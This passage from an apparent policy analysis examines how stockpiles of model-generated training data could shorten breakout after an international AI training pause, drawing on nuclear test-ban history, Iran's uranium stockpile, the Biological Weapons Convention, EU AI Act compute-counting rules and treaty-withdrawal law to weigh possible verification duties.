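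*Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), an American intelligence estimate written that week, says "contingent" work at the test sites had been under way for many months. It attributes the decision to resume testing to military demands, especially for tests related to missile defence, and to the confrontation over Berlin. It also says that in the spring Soviet leaders probably expected the United States to resume first. The preparations may therefore have begun partly in case the United States resumed testing, and then let Khrushchev act within about five weeks of deciding to resume.

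President Kennedy authorised underground tests on 5 September, and the first took place ten days later. He announced preparations for atmospheric tests on 2 November, but those tests did not start until late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet series began. In the address published as the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), he said that the Soviet tests had not by themselves produced nuclear superiority but had given Soviet laboratories enough data for two or three years of analysis. American scientists had analysed their own 1958 results repeatedly and could learn nothing more without new tests. A party that spends a long training ban repeatedly analysing the output of the same models could reach a similar limit.

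Kennedy also rejected another uninspected moratorium with American laboratories on standby. He said that good scientists would not keep preparing an experiment that might never take place, and that the government had studied the option and "found it impossible of execution".

### American readiness after 1963

A year and a half later, the United States tried something close to what he had rejected. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. To win support in the Senate, the government promised several safeguards, including maintaining the facilities and resources needed to resume atmospheric testing promptly.

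The N.Z. Press Association's *Nuclear Tests* reported in September 1964 that the US government wanted to be able to resume atmospheric nuclear tests within two or three months, and would hold a rehearsal near Johnston Island. Full-scale exercises followed every year until 1968, with bombers dropping instrumented dummies. The 1967 exercise involved 971 people. The crews of three aircraft fitted out as flying laboratories also studied solar eclipses and the northern lights, which gave them interesting work and kept them in practice.

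The Atomic Energy Commission's *Nevada Operations Office Planning Directive for Off-Continent Activities* (1970) shows how this capacity declined. The United States reached two-month readiness in 1965. In October 1969, the commission and the Defense Department cut the programme for budgetary and technical reasons. They ended joint exercises, halved the contractors' work and disposed of most of the support equipment. After these cuts, planners expected to need five to six months for the first tests of new devices and 12 to 14 months for some high-altitude tests. According to Sandia, the programme ended in 1975, after President Ford removed the word "promptly" from the safeguard.

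Neither superpower returned to atmospheric testing. Readiness may have discouraged a Soviet breach in the 1960s, but the treaty outlasted the programme by decades, so other reasons for compliance must have been enough once the programme ended. An archive of data is far cheaper to maintain than an air fleet and an island base. Keeping the engineers who would train a model on it is harder, because Kennedy's argument about idle scientists applies to them.

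### Iran's enriched uranium

For uranium, breakout time usually means the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. It doesn't include building the bomb. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent of the isotope U-235, reactor fuel typically contains 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons-grade uranium contains about 90 per cent. Centrifuges raise the concentration by separating the isotopes, and engineers measure their effort in separative work units (SWU). With m for mass and x for the share of U-235, the effort is

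work = m_product V(x_product) + m_waste V(x_waste) − m_feed V(x_feed),

where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)).

Most of the work of enriching uranium comes early. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent U-235, so a centrifuge plant has to process about 140 atoms for every atom of U-235. At 60 per cent, it has to process fewer than two. A state that stockpiles enriched uranium has therefore already done this early work, just as a developer that stockpiles model-generated data has already generated it.

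Under the 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers, Iran agreed to hold no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride (202.8 kg of uranium), enriched to at most 3.67 per cent, for 15 years. For ten years, it could enrich with only 5,060 of its basic centrifuges. It also shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched material to Russia.

The table shows an illustrative calculation for 25 kg of U-235, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats as a significant quantity for a weapon. The calculation assumes 0.9 SWU per centrifuge per year and leaves out the time needed to reconfigure the plant.

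| Starting material | Work needed (SWU) | Time with 5,060 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium only | 5,360 | 14 months |
| The permitted stock, then natural uranium | 4,420 | 12 months |
| About 840 kg of uranium at 3.67% | 1,460 | 4 months |
| About 49 kg of uranium at 60% | 62 | 5 days |

These figures assume that the waste left after enrichment contains 0.3 per cent U-235 for natural uranium, 0.7 per cent for the 3.67 per cent material and 20 per cent for the 60 per cent material. The permitted stock contained only 7.4 kg of U-235, so Iran could not have made a bomb from it alone. American officials estimated that breakout time rose from two to three months before the deal, when Iran had more uranium and more working centrifuges, to a year or more under it.

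The United States withdrew in May 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran stayed under the cap for more than a year, exceeded it in July 2019, and began enriching to 60 per cent in April 2021. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that breakout time had fallen from about 12 months in 2018 to about 12 days. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when Israel attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. Under the table's assumptions, that was enough for about nine bombs. The United States joined the attack, and for months afterwards inspectors could not verify where the uranium was.

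The 2015 nuclear deal's cap on Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium worked while Iran observed it, and other governments could clearly tell when Iran stopped. The deal was less effective at restricting what Iran learned, because it allowed limited research on better centrifuges, which Iran later installed in large numbers.

### How data differs from uranium

Iran no longer had the uranium it shipped to Russia, but a party that hands over a disk of training data may have kept a copy. Destroying the disk in front of inspectors is weak evidence that no copies remain.

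A party can train any number of models on the same dataset, whereas uranium in one bomb cannot be used in another. It can also give an ally a copy and keep its own. Two allies could each generate half a stockpile and exchange copies, so each would have all of it for half the work.

The uranium cap also depends on a physical threshold. A bomb needs a minimum amount of U-235, so negotiators could set a limit that left a margin below it. AI training data has no equivalent threshold in tokens. The worked example used 10^13 tokens, but Lu and colleagues improved a model with about 30,000 stored answers. A volume limit low enough to prohibit a set that small would also prohibit a great deal of ordinary record-keeping.

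Stockpiled training data can lose its value much faster than stockpiled uranium. U-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, while a better teacher model can make a set of traces obsolete in months. The data's owner may therefore have to keep replacing it or use it soon.

### Why each side may stockpile

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each decide whether to stockpile data, and their agreement has an even chance of ending. If it ends and only one has a stockpile, that party gains 10 points and the other loses 10. If both have one, neither gains a lead, but each loses 4 points because the renewed race is faster and more dangerous. A party that builds a stockpile also loses 1 point, whether or not the agreement ends. The numbers are invented to illustrate the incentives. Each cell gives A's expected result, then B's.

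| | B does not stockpile | B stockpiles |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not stockpile** | 0, 0 | −5, 4 |
| **A stockpiles** | 4, −5 | −3, −3 |

If B has no stockpile, A does better by building one (a payoff of 4 instead of 0). If B has one, A still does better by building one (−3 instead of −5). The same is true for B, so both stockpile and get −3, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if neither did. Fear of being the unprepared party is enough to cause this, even if neither plans a violation.

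The result depends on p, the probability that the agreement ends. Stockpiling is worthwhile against an unprepared rival when 10p > 1, and against a prepared one when (10 − 4)p > 1. Neither party therefore has a reason to stockpile if p is below 10 per cent, and each should stockpile whatever the other does if p is above about 17 per cent. Friedman writes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A's own analysis gives a roughly 48 per cent chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. The thresholds fall with the cost of stockpiling. If the cost were 0.1 instead of 1, as it could be for a company that already archives its models' output, they would be 1 and 1.7 per cent.

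A known expiry date raises p to 1. In the example, stockpiling then improves a party's result by 9 points against an unprepared rival and by 5 against a prepared one, compared with 4 and 2 when p is 0.5. A party that knows the date can also generate most of its data in the final months, so the data is still fresh when the agreement ends. As the date approaches, the parties have less future cooperation to lose by preparing.

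In 1978 President Carter's government was considering a ban on all nuclear tests for three or five years. The *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980) records the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's view that a three-year ban with provision for testing afterwards would be less risky than a five-year ban with no such assurance. Even with the shorter ban, they wanted a safeguards programme to ensure that testing resumed when it expired. They also doubted that a short ban with an announced option to resume would do much to stop other countries from developing nuclear weapons. An expiry date may still be worth having if a state would otherwise refuse to sign, but its military will probably start preparing for that date.

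### When mutual stockpiles deter exit

Leaving an agreement is a separate decision from stockpiling. Suppose two parties, A and B, have 10,000 chips each, and B starts its own project 30 days after A leaves. By the earlier estimate, each party needs 311 days to break out without a stockpile and 78 days with a fully useful one.

| Who has a stockpile | A finishes | B finishes | A's lead | Days from B's start to A's finish |
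|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Day 311 | Day 341 | 30 days | 281 |
| Only A | Day 78 | Day 341 | 263 days | 48 |
| Both | Day 78 | Day 108 | 30 days | 48 |

If A already has a stockpile, B can remove most of A's advantage by building one too. This gives A less reason to leave the agreement, provided A knows about B's stockpile and believes B could use it. Even a secret stockpile would protect B if A left, though it would not deter A from leaving.

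When both sides have stockpiles, A's lead is the same 30 days as when neither does, but governments have 48 days instead of 281 to persuade or stop A. If they think a 30-day lead could be decisive, mutual stockpiles make the situation more dangerous, because each side would have to react quickly to ambiguous evidence, knowing the other was under the same pressure.

A party also has a reason to leave early if its stored data will lose value. If it expects a rival's better teacher model to make its traces obsolete, it gains more by using them now than by waiting. Vulnerable chips also encourage early exit, since stored data is useless to a party that can no longer train on it. Deterrence is therefore most plausible when both stockpiles keep their value and both parties expect their chips to survive the other's exit.

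### Dry tinder

The Plan A team worries about "dry tinder", meaning resources, mainly computing power, that accumulate while an agreement holds and speed up progress if it fails. The plan would still have both countries build more chips during the slowdown, because extra chips would let developers choose safer but less efficient methods, and because inspectors can guard chips more easily than algorithms. If the deal collapsed, however, those chips could make the race faster than it would have been without a slowdown. One team member still thinks even a simple slowdown would probably be better than none, though not reliably so.

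As a remedy, the team proposes making the chips easy to destroy. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal broke down, each owner would destroy its centres rather than let its rival seize them, and both would fall back on smaller reserves agreed in advance. Friedman objects that exposed data centres could invite a pre-emptive attack or seizure, or lead an owner to destroy them because of a false alarm. He contrasts them with nuclear forces that can survive a first strike, whose owners aren't under pressure to use them before they are destroyed.

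Destroying the chips would leave stored data untouched, because a party could keep copies at home. It might make the data more important, because a stockpile saves more time when its owner has fewer chips left. If the reserves held a hundredth of the earlier computing power, they would need five years to generate as much data as 5 per cent of the earlier power could generate in one. Training would also be slower, so breakout would still take longer overall, but the delay would be shorter than negotiators might expect if they counted only chips.

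### The search for earlier overhangs

An overhang here is a gap that opens when an outside event stops a technology while its main input keeps improving. Once the pause ends, progress should be unusually fast until the technology returns to its old trend. If accumulated resources usually cause such a burst, there should be examples in other technologies. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs, from 21 historical case studies and a database with 135 entries, and found no good example.

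The closest case was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, and engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during the pause. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, though not quite to the earlier trend. Fibre-optic cables fit the expected curve better, but their pause came from a technical difficulty rather than an outside event. After the United States repealed Prohibition, Americans drank less than they had before it, so there is no sign that the cost of alcohol suddenly fell.

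AI Impacts suggests several explanations. Governments rarely lift a ban completely. For example, research on recombinant DNA remained under stricter rules after its temporary halt in 1974. Investors and skilled workers leave a field that might stay closed. An input to the field may also improve more slowly once its main customer stops buying, as could happen to AI chips.

Some readers of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* drew the opposite conclusion from the same cases. One argued that nuclear power has a design overhang, because engineers have developed better reactors that hardly anyone has built. This reader expected that lifting regulation would bring slow growth while the industry recruited and trained a new workforce, then faster growth.

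Some of the explanations apply to a data stockpile better than others. The loss of skilled people would slow the stockpile's owner as much as anyone else. But if an agreement permits inference, the main demand for AI chips would continue and models could keep adding to the supply of data. The search also dealt mostly with commercial technologies, whose developers had no rival state to prepare against.

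States that did prepare had mixed results. Japan got its first converted carrier four years after the limits ended. The Soviet Union carried out 45 tests in two months, but that number doesn't show how much it gained, and Kennedy denied that the tests had immediately changed the nuclear balance. Iran's breakout time fell well below its level before the deal, although nobody knows how far it would have fallen without the deal. AI Impacts concludes that an overhang after an AI pause is plausible and worth worrying about, but that progress would more likely resume at its old pace or more slowly.

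## Obligations while the agreement is in force

Negotiators have the best chance of limiting a stockpile while an agreement is in force, when inspectors can still enter the data centres and each party still wants the others to comply. Existing texts do little to limit stockpiles of data. The MIRI draft allows limits on stockpiling chips but not data, and the European Union's rules count synthetic data only towards a particular model. Negotiators could add at least five duties, which differ in what inspectors could check and in whether they apply before training begins.

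### The gap in the MIRI draft

The definition of a training run in Article II of the draft leaves out the generation of text, but reinforcement learning is a harder case. The definition covers it by name, and a normal run includes both the model's attempts and the updates, so an inspector could reasonably count the FLOP for both. If the party had generated and stored the attempts a month earlier, the run would contain only the updates. By the earlier formulas, the party could then do a third more training under the same limit if it trained on every attempt, and more than four times as much if it kept one token in ten.

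Article II lists "data generation" among the methods used to create frontier models. But the same definition excludes methods that leave a trained model's parameters unchanged, and gives prompting as an example. Operators usually generate data by prompting a model, so the text is ambiguous about whether it covers this.

The draft's technical body could still restrict how parties use a stockpile. It keeps a whitelist of techniques, and training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only those. If the list omitted training on stored model output, a party could build a stockpile but couldn't use it in a supervised run. The draft's limits on research would probably also cover inventing a much better way to generate data, but they wouldn't stop a party from using a known method for longer.

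The clearest rule on stockpiling is in Article VI, which lets the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, limit how many AI chips the parties produce each year. Scher and colleagues included this power to prevent stockpiling that would help a party build superintelligence sooner after withdrawing. Stored data could have the same effect, but none of the fifteen articles gives the council a similar power over it. A limit on chips would slow a party's stockpiling of data, but it would also leave the party with fewer chips after withdrawing, so a finished stockpile would save it more time.

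Article VII allows the technical body to restrict the speed of chips, their memory bandwidth and the connections between them so that inspectors can tell inference from prohibited work. The restrictions are not meant to limit what inference produces, although lower memory bandwidth would slow generation in particular.

Inspectors would see stored data if a party applied to train on it. For any run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer must give the technical body's staff supervised access to the training data, and the body can refuse the run if the access is inadequate. The commentary suggests that officials could also look for data meant to teach a model dangerous tasks, such as automating AI research. These checks apply only to declared runs, and a party that trains in breach of the agreement won't report its data.

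The parties could close the gap without a new treaty. The technical body can propose changes to technical definitions, so it could try to redefine training computation to include generating training data, though either council member could veto the change. An entirely new duty would probably need an amendment, which requires the council's consensus.

### How the European Union counts synthetic data

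The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it calls models "with systemic risk". These developers must evaluate their models, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP. As Ord noted, that total includes inference done for training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to calculate it.

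A developer should generally count all computation that has contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. If the model trains on synthetic data that isn't public, this includes the computation used to generate the data, including any samples the developer discarded. In the guidelines' example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. The computation for all 100 counts, because the developer needed them to find those ten.

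Several things don't count:

- synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data
- the training of the teacher model used in distillation
- failed experiments in generating data, if the developer discards the results
- evaluations that only measure what a model can do

In the worked example, the developer would count 2 × 10^25 FLOP for generation and 6 × 10^24 for training. The total, 2.6 × 10^25, is well over the threshold, although the training alone is below it. A developer who downloaded the same data from a public website would count only the 6 × 10^24 FLOP for training.

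The total is a poor measure of the data's value. By the earlier estimates, generating DeepSeek's 800,000 traces and training the student on them took about 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly a five-thousandth of the threshold. The computation used to train R1, which made the traces valuable, doesn't count towards the student's total. The guidelines also accept estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent, so a developer could in good faith report 8 × 10^24 for a model that had passed 10^25.

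The main limit is that computation is counted separately for each model. A company could use 2 × 10^25 FLOP to generate data, twice the threshold, and none of it would count if the company had no model in view. The duty to notify can begin before training ends. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will reach the threshold. But this duty cannot arise until the developer has planned a model. Another limit is that passing the threshold adds duties but does not prohibit training.

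The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. The Commission may have revised them. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates guidelines on the same subject to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another, while the Commission's page gives 18 July 2025. The update describes the same threshold for general-purpose models as the 2025 text, so the firm may instead have got the date wrong.

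### Counting generation towards the training limit

A training agreement could adopt the EU's method and count generation towards its own limit. Suppose a student is the same size as its teacher and trains for one pass on synthetic data alone. If the developer keeps a fraction f of the teacher's output, the total is

training FLOP × (1 + 1/(3f)).

The table applies this to the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

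| Share of output kept | Total FLOP for each FLOP of training | Most training the limit would allow |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.33 | 7.5 × 10^23 |
| One token in ten | 4.33 | 2.3 × 10^23 |
| One token in 64 | 22.3 | 4.5 × 10^22 |

The rule would therefore restrict highly selective datasets most, which are the ones that save the most time in a breakout. It would hardly affect a small set of traces like DeepSeek's.

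Inspectors at declared data centres could measure how much computation went into inference. To apply the rule, they would also need to know which outputs ended up in a training set. They would depend on the developer's records for this. For example, a model might answer a customer's question in March, and the developer might add the answer to a training set in December.

The burden would fall on developers of permitted models, such as a medical model trained partly on synthetic patient records. The MIRI draft already lets the technical body make exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, and those exceptions could be extended to the data used in that work.

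The duty to count generation compute toward a training run's total applies only once a developer proposes a run, because until then there is no total to add it to. It also does little to stop a party that intends to break the agreement. The training run in the worked example is already six times over the MIRI limit, so it would be prohibited whether or not the compute used to generate the data was counted.

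Negotiators could make the rule apply earlier by counting the computation used to generate data against each party as it happens, whether or not a model has been trained on the data. They would then have to separate data meant for training from all other output. If a model with 10^11 active parameters processed the 3.2 quadrillion tokens that Google reported for one month, it would use more than 10^24 FLOP in little more than an hour.

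They would also have to decide whether to keep the EU's exemption for public data. With the exemption, a party could publish its stockpile to avoid having the compute used to generate it counted. Its rivals could download the data, so nobody would gain a lead from it, but breakout times would fall for every party and for states outside the agreement.

### Banning generation for prohibited training

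A ban could depend on the purpose of the data instead of its quantity. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, takes this approach because developing a vaccine may require the same microbes as making a weapon. Under Article I, states may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes.

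An equivalent rule might forbid parties to generate or keep synthetic data of types and in quantities that have no justification for uses the agreement permits. This wording would help inspectors, who couldn't observe an operator's intentions but could ask what a dataset was for. A company with ten trillion tokens of checked mathematics solutions and no plans for a permitted model would struggle to answer.

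Some features of a dataset would suggest that its owner meant to train on it, such as repeated attempts at the same problem stored with scores and token probabilities. Customer records rarely need all of these. But evaluations can produce similar files. Testing a model 64 times on each of 500 problems gives 32,000 scored answers, slightly more than Lu and colleagues used for their whole offline training stage.

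Under a ban based on purpose, developers of permitted models and people who test models would have to document why they kept their data. Some might delete useful material to avoid suspicion, even though the ban in principle burdens no lawful use.

The ban would apply from the moment a party began generating data for a forbidden purpose, long before any training. Violations would be hard to prove. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and talks on a verification protocol failed in 2001. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years after joining, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. As Scher and colleagues note, the convention's members have relied on review conferences every five years and non-binding confidence-building measures to strengthen it.

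The MIRI draft would give investigators more sources of evidence, including auditors inside high-risk organisations and interviews with researchers. It would also protect people who report actual or planned violations, and offer them asylum. An engineer who had helped to assemble a stockpile could explain its purpose, which might not be clear from the files alone.

The draft also avoids the problem of proving intent when a developer exceeds the training limits without authorisation, because it presumes that the developer is trying to build superintelligence. Generating data doesn't exceed any limit, so the presumption doesn't apply to it. Negotiators could add a similar presumption for large collections of scored attempts that a party fails to declare.

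A ban on generating data for prohibited training would still leave a loophole in an agreement with an expiry date. Training after that date isn't prohibited, so a party could truthfully say it was saving data for lawful use. The Biological Weapons Convention avoids this problem because it has no expiry date. A temporary agreement would have to forbid data meant for any training that its limits would prohibit if they were still in force.

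### Capping the volume of stored data

Under a cap, inspectors could measure the data stored at declared sites and compare it with the limit, without having to prove why the party had kept it. They would have much more trouble confirming that nothing was stored elsewhere, since the 40 terabytes in the worked example fit on a few disks. Restricting traffic out of the data centre wouldn't help much, because a single 100-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer that amount in under an hour.

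The cap would apply before training, but it would also restrict a lot of ordinary business. At the volume Google reported in May, its models handle 10^13 tokens in a little over two hours, so a cap of that size would prevent a large provider from keeping even one day's records for billing, fraud investigations or safety research. A small company might never reach the cap, even if it collected data solely for training.

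Negotiators could instead cap particular kinds of data, such as scored attempts and checked solutions, and exempt ordinary conversations. Inspectors would then have to open files and classify them, which would expose more commercial secrets. Negotiators would also have to set the cap very low to catch a dataset as small as Lu and colleagues'.

A cap also would not stop a stockpile from becoming more valuable. A party at its limit could keep replacing easy problems with harder ones, or early solutions with better ones found through longer search. A cap therefore works best against bulk pre-training text, but rewriting that text in advance saves little time.

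### Limiting how long data may be kept

A retention limit would require a party to delete model output after a fixed period. It would suit a training freeze, because stored traces and rollouts can keep most of their value for years while training is frozen.

If a party must delete everything after 90 days, its stockpile can never contain more than 90 days of work. If 5 per cent of its chips generate data and the number of chips stays the same, the stockpile would save at most 4.5 days in a breakout, compared with 91 days for five years of work without a limit. A party that used all its chips for the final 90 days could save up to 90 days, provided the project needed that much data, but it would have to stop serving its customers, which would attract attention.

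All this assumes that the party deletes the data. Inspectors could check deletion records and search declared storage, but they couldn't rule out another copy. Staff could also keep a copy without official approval. In 1975 a US Senate committee led by Frank Church found that staff at the Central Intelligence Agency had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, despite President Nixon's order five years earlier to destroy such stocks.

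Retention limits would burden anyone who needs old records. Hospitals may have to keep advice that a model gave about a patient, courts may need evidence, and scientists need their original outputs so others can check their results. Exceptions for these uses would preserve a lot of data, though much of it would have little value for training a frontier model. The limit could be stricter for scored attempts, which have fewer uses outside AI development.

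A retention limit, like a volume cap, applies before training. It could conflict with verification, because some methods of checking what a data centre has done require its operator to keep the outputs.

### Declaring stored data and committing to it

The remaining option is to let parties keep their data but require each to declare how many traces, rollouts, tasks and tokens of pre-training text it holds. Other governments could use these figures to estimate each party's breakout time. If a party with 10,000 chips declared the full dataset in the worked example, they would know to allow for a breakout of about 78 days instead of 311.

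Inspectors could examine a declared dataset, but a declaration alone wouldn't show that the party had declared everything. A party might also hesitate to describe data that reveals its methods or its customers' business. Cryptography could help a party keep that information secret and, to some extent, show that its declaration is complete.

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. The same file always gives the same code, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct an unpredictable file from its code, or find another file with the same code. An operator can therefore hand over the code to commit to data without showing it. An inspector who later demands the file can recalculate the code and confirm that nobody has altered it.

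Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose fingerprinting everything that enters or leaves an AI data centre. In their design, a gateway sits between the computing cluster and the outside world. It hashes the contents of each message and removes variations in timing and addressing that could carry hidden information. Inspectors receive only the hashes and record when they arrived. Optical splitters copy the light signal so the operator can check that the equipment sends the inspectors nothing else. Neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other.

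Later, the inspectors can choose some hashes and demand the original messages. The operator sends these to a separate, secure facility, which reruns the declared work and checks whether the output matches. The inspectors learn the result without reading the messages. Cankaya and colleagues specify the gateway but leave the rerunning and the legal assessment to other work. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, and they intend the design to work for clusters of 100,000 chips or more.

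The records could provide evidence about a later training set. Suppose supervised training is replacing an agreement, as in Plan A, and a developer submits its data for approval. If an item matches a hash recorded three years earlier, the inspector knows the item had crossed the data centre's boundary by then. The new rules could then exclude it or count its generation towards the training limit.

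If training data failed to match the gateway's hashes, that would prove very little. The gateway hashes messages in transit, and a chatbot often sends each token in its own package with about 200 bytes of formatting. A developer preparing training data would remove the formatting and might correct the text, so even an honest copy would have a different hash. To check the copy, the inspector would need the original messages and a record of each change. The gateway would have no hash for data generated at an undeclared site or data that stayed inside the cluster, although Cankaya and colleagues plan to describe further taps on the cluster's internal network.

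A dated hash also shows only that data existed by that date, not that it was new, so commitments are useful for proving that an archive is old. A party could commit to its collection of human-written text when the agreement began, and an inspector could later confirm that nothing had been added. To show that synthetic data was new, a developer could include in each prompt an unpredictable number that the inspectors had published that day. If the secure facility reran the prompt and got the same answer, the inspectors would know that the answer wasn't older than the number.

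Commitments therefore work better if the developer has to show where its data came from. An agreement could allow supervised training only on data that the developer had traced to an approved source. Inspectors wouldn't have to prove that an item came from a stockpile, because the developer would have to leave out anything it couldn't trace.

Most of the burden would be storage and confidentiality. In Cankaya and colleagues' scheme, the operator must keep everything that contributed to a hash for as long as the agreement requires. With 200 bytes of formatting per token, the teacher's 10^14 tokens in the worked example would take up about 20 petabytes, roughly 50 times as much as the bare text. This is close to a worst case, since a package can contain several tokens.

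The scheme would also require an operator to keep material that a retention limit would require it to delete. A ten-year audit period would produce a ten-year archive of model output. Negotiators could shorten the period to 90 days and require deletion afterwards, but inspectors could not then investigate older work. The parties could also keep the archive in a facility under joint control, provided they could agree on who would hold it if the agreement failed.

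A duty to declare data, or to commit to it with hashes, applies as soon as a party generates or stores the data, before any training. The duty doesn't shrink the stockpile. The hashes affect later training only if someone inspects the training set, so a party that expelled the inspectors could train on every file it had declared.

### What OpenAI paused in August and September 2026

All five duties would allow inference to continue. Stopping some of it would limit a stockpile more directly. Two pauses that OpenAI announced in 2026 show how much the scope of such a rule matters. Both followed security incidents involving the company's AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software, and neither was meant to limit stored data.

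Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August. These measures applied to training, so they would have stopped rollouts inside the paused runs but not the separate generation of answers for later use. A company using 5 per cent of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI could generate half the worked example's data in two weeks. There is no report that OpenAI did this.

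The September pause was broader. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, as well as evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)". Tool use includes running code, searching the web and operating other software. Such a pause would stop the models from producing new records of software work, which are slow to generate and hard to replace.

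It would still leave several sources of data. The most capable models could presumably answer mathematics questions without tools, and a separate program could check the answers afterwards, unless OpenAI's broad definition covered that too. Less capable models could keep working normally. They would be worse at generating training data for difficult problems but, on Kang and colleagues' evidence, good enough at rewriting web pages.

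OpenAI could adopt these limits without negotiating with anyone, and said that it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The September rule would be much harder to accept as a treaty obligation, because many customers use advanced models to write and run software. Inspectors would also have to distinguish a model that was using tools from one that was only producing text. They might detect some tool use from a data centre's outside traffic, but that traffic might not reveal a model running code on another machine in the same building.

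## Obligations on lapse, withdrawal or breach

When an agreement ends, or a party leaves it, its limits on training normally end too. A party may then train on any data it has stored, unless the agreement includes duties that outlast it. International law allows such duties, and the UN Security Council has encouraged similar terms for countries that leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. These duties are much easier to enforce on chips than on data.

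### What treaty law leaves in force

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, signed in 1969, contains the general rules on how treaties operate and end. The United States never ratified it, but the International Court of Justice has treated its rules on breach as largely customary law, which also binds states that are not parties to the convention.

Under Article 70, parties no longer have to perform a treaty once it ends, "unless the treaty otherwise provides". Rights and obligations survive if they arose from carrying out the treaty before it ended. The same rule applies to a state that withdraws, from the day its withdrawal takes effect. If an agreement required a party to delete a dataset in March, and the party withdrew in June without deleting it, it would still be responsible for that failure. But it could lawfully keep, and train on, any data it had kept lawfully until then.

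Article 60 defines a material breach as the unjustified repudiation of a treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. In a treaty between two states, a material breach by one entitles the other to end or suspend the treaty. In a larger treaty, the other parties can do so if they all agree. A single innocent party can also suspend the treaty for itself if the breach radically changes every party's position, as a prohibited training run might.

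These remedies free the innocent parties from their promises but don't stop the violator. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, for example, banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. As Scher and colleagues note, it had no expiry date, but the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian non-compliance. If one state broke a training agreement, the others would similarly gain the right to race, which would be more useful to a state with its own stockpile of training data.

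The convention's default procedure is also slow. Under Article 65, a state that wants to end or suspend a treaty because of a breach must notify the other parties and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for objections. If a party objects and the states can't settle the matter within 12 months, any of them can start conciliation. The conciliation commission then has a year to write a non-binding report. By the earlier estimates, a party with 10,000 chips and a fully useful stockpile could break out in 78 days, before the three-month wait ended. Article 60 lets a treaty set its own response to a breach, so negotiators could write a faster procedure.

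The parties could also write a clause that stays in force after exit. For example, it might bind each party to the rules on inspection and chips for two years after the agreement ended or the party left, whatever the reason. The clause would have to name an inspector and a way to settle disputes, because the agreement's institutions might have closed. The parties could still cancel the clause if they all agreed, and a state willing to break the training ban might ignore it.

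Under Article 43 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, leaving a treaty doesn't release a state from duties it has under international law independently of that treaty. A separate agreement, such as a chip-supply contract between two governments, could therefore still bind the buyer after it leaves the training agreement.

### Leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must explain those events and give three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council.

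North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), then suspended the notice in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that only one day of the old notice remained. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to revoke a notice before it takes effect, but has no rule for pausing one. NPT members have never agreed on whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. A training agreement could prevent a similar dispute by requiring a full new notice period after any suspension.

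North Korea also had something like a lawful stockpile. Since the mid-1990s, international inspectors had monitored about 8,000 spent fuel rods there, which contained plutonium that North Korea had agreed not to extract. It expelled the inspectors in December 2002, said the following year that it had finished processing the rods, and tested a nuclear device in 2006. The inspectors had known exactly where the material was, but they couldn't protect it after they left.

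The Security Council imposed sanctions after the test. After another test in 2009, it demanded that North Korea "immediately retract" its withdrawal (*Full Text of UN Resolution 1874*). North Korea did not comply.

Later that year the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1887, which contains three points about withdrawal (text in United Nations, *Historic Summit of Security Council Pledges Support for Progress*, 2009).

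- A state remains responsible for violations it committed before it withdrew.
- The Council encourages suppliers to require a right to the return of nuclear material and equipment if the buyer ends or breaks its inspection agreement. The right would extend to plutonium or enriched uranium that the buyer had made with them.
- The Council urges suppliers to require that inspections of those items continue even if the buyer ends its inspection agreement.

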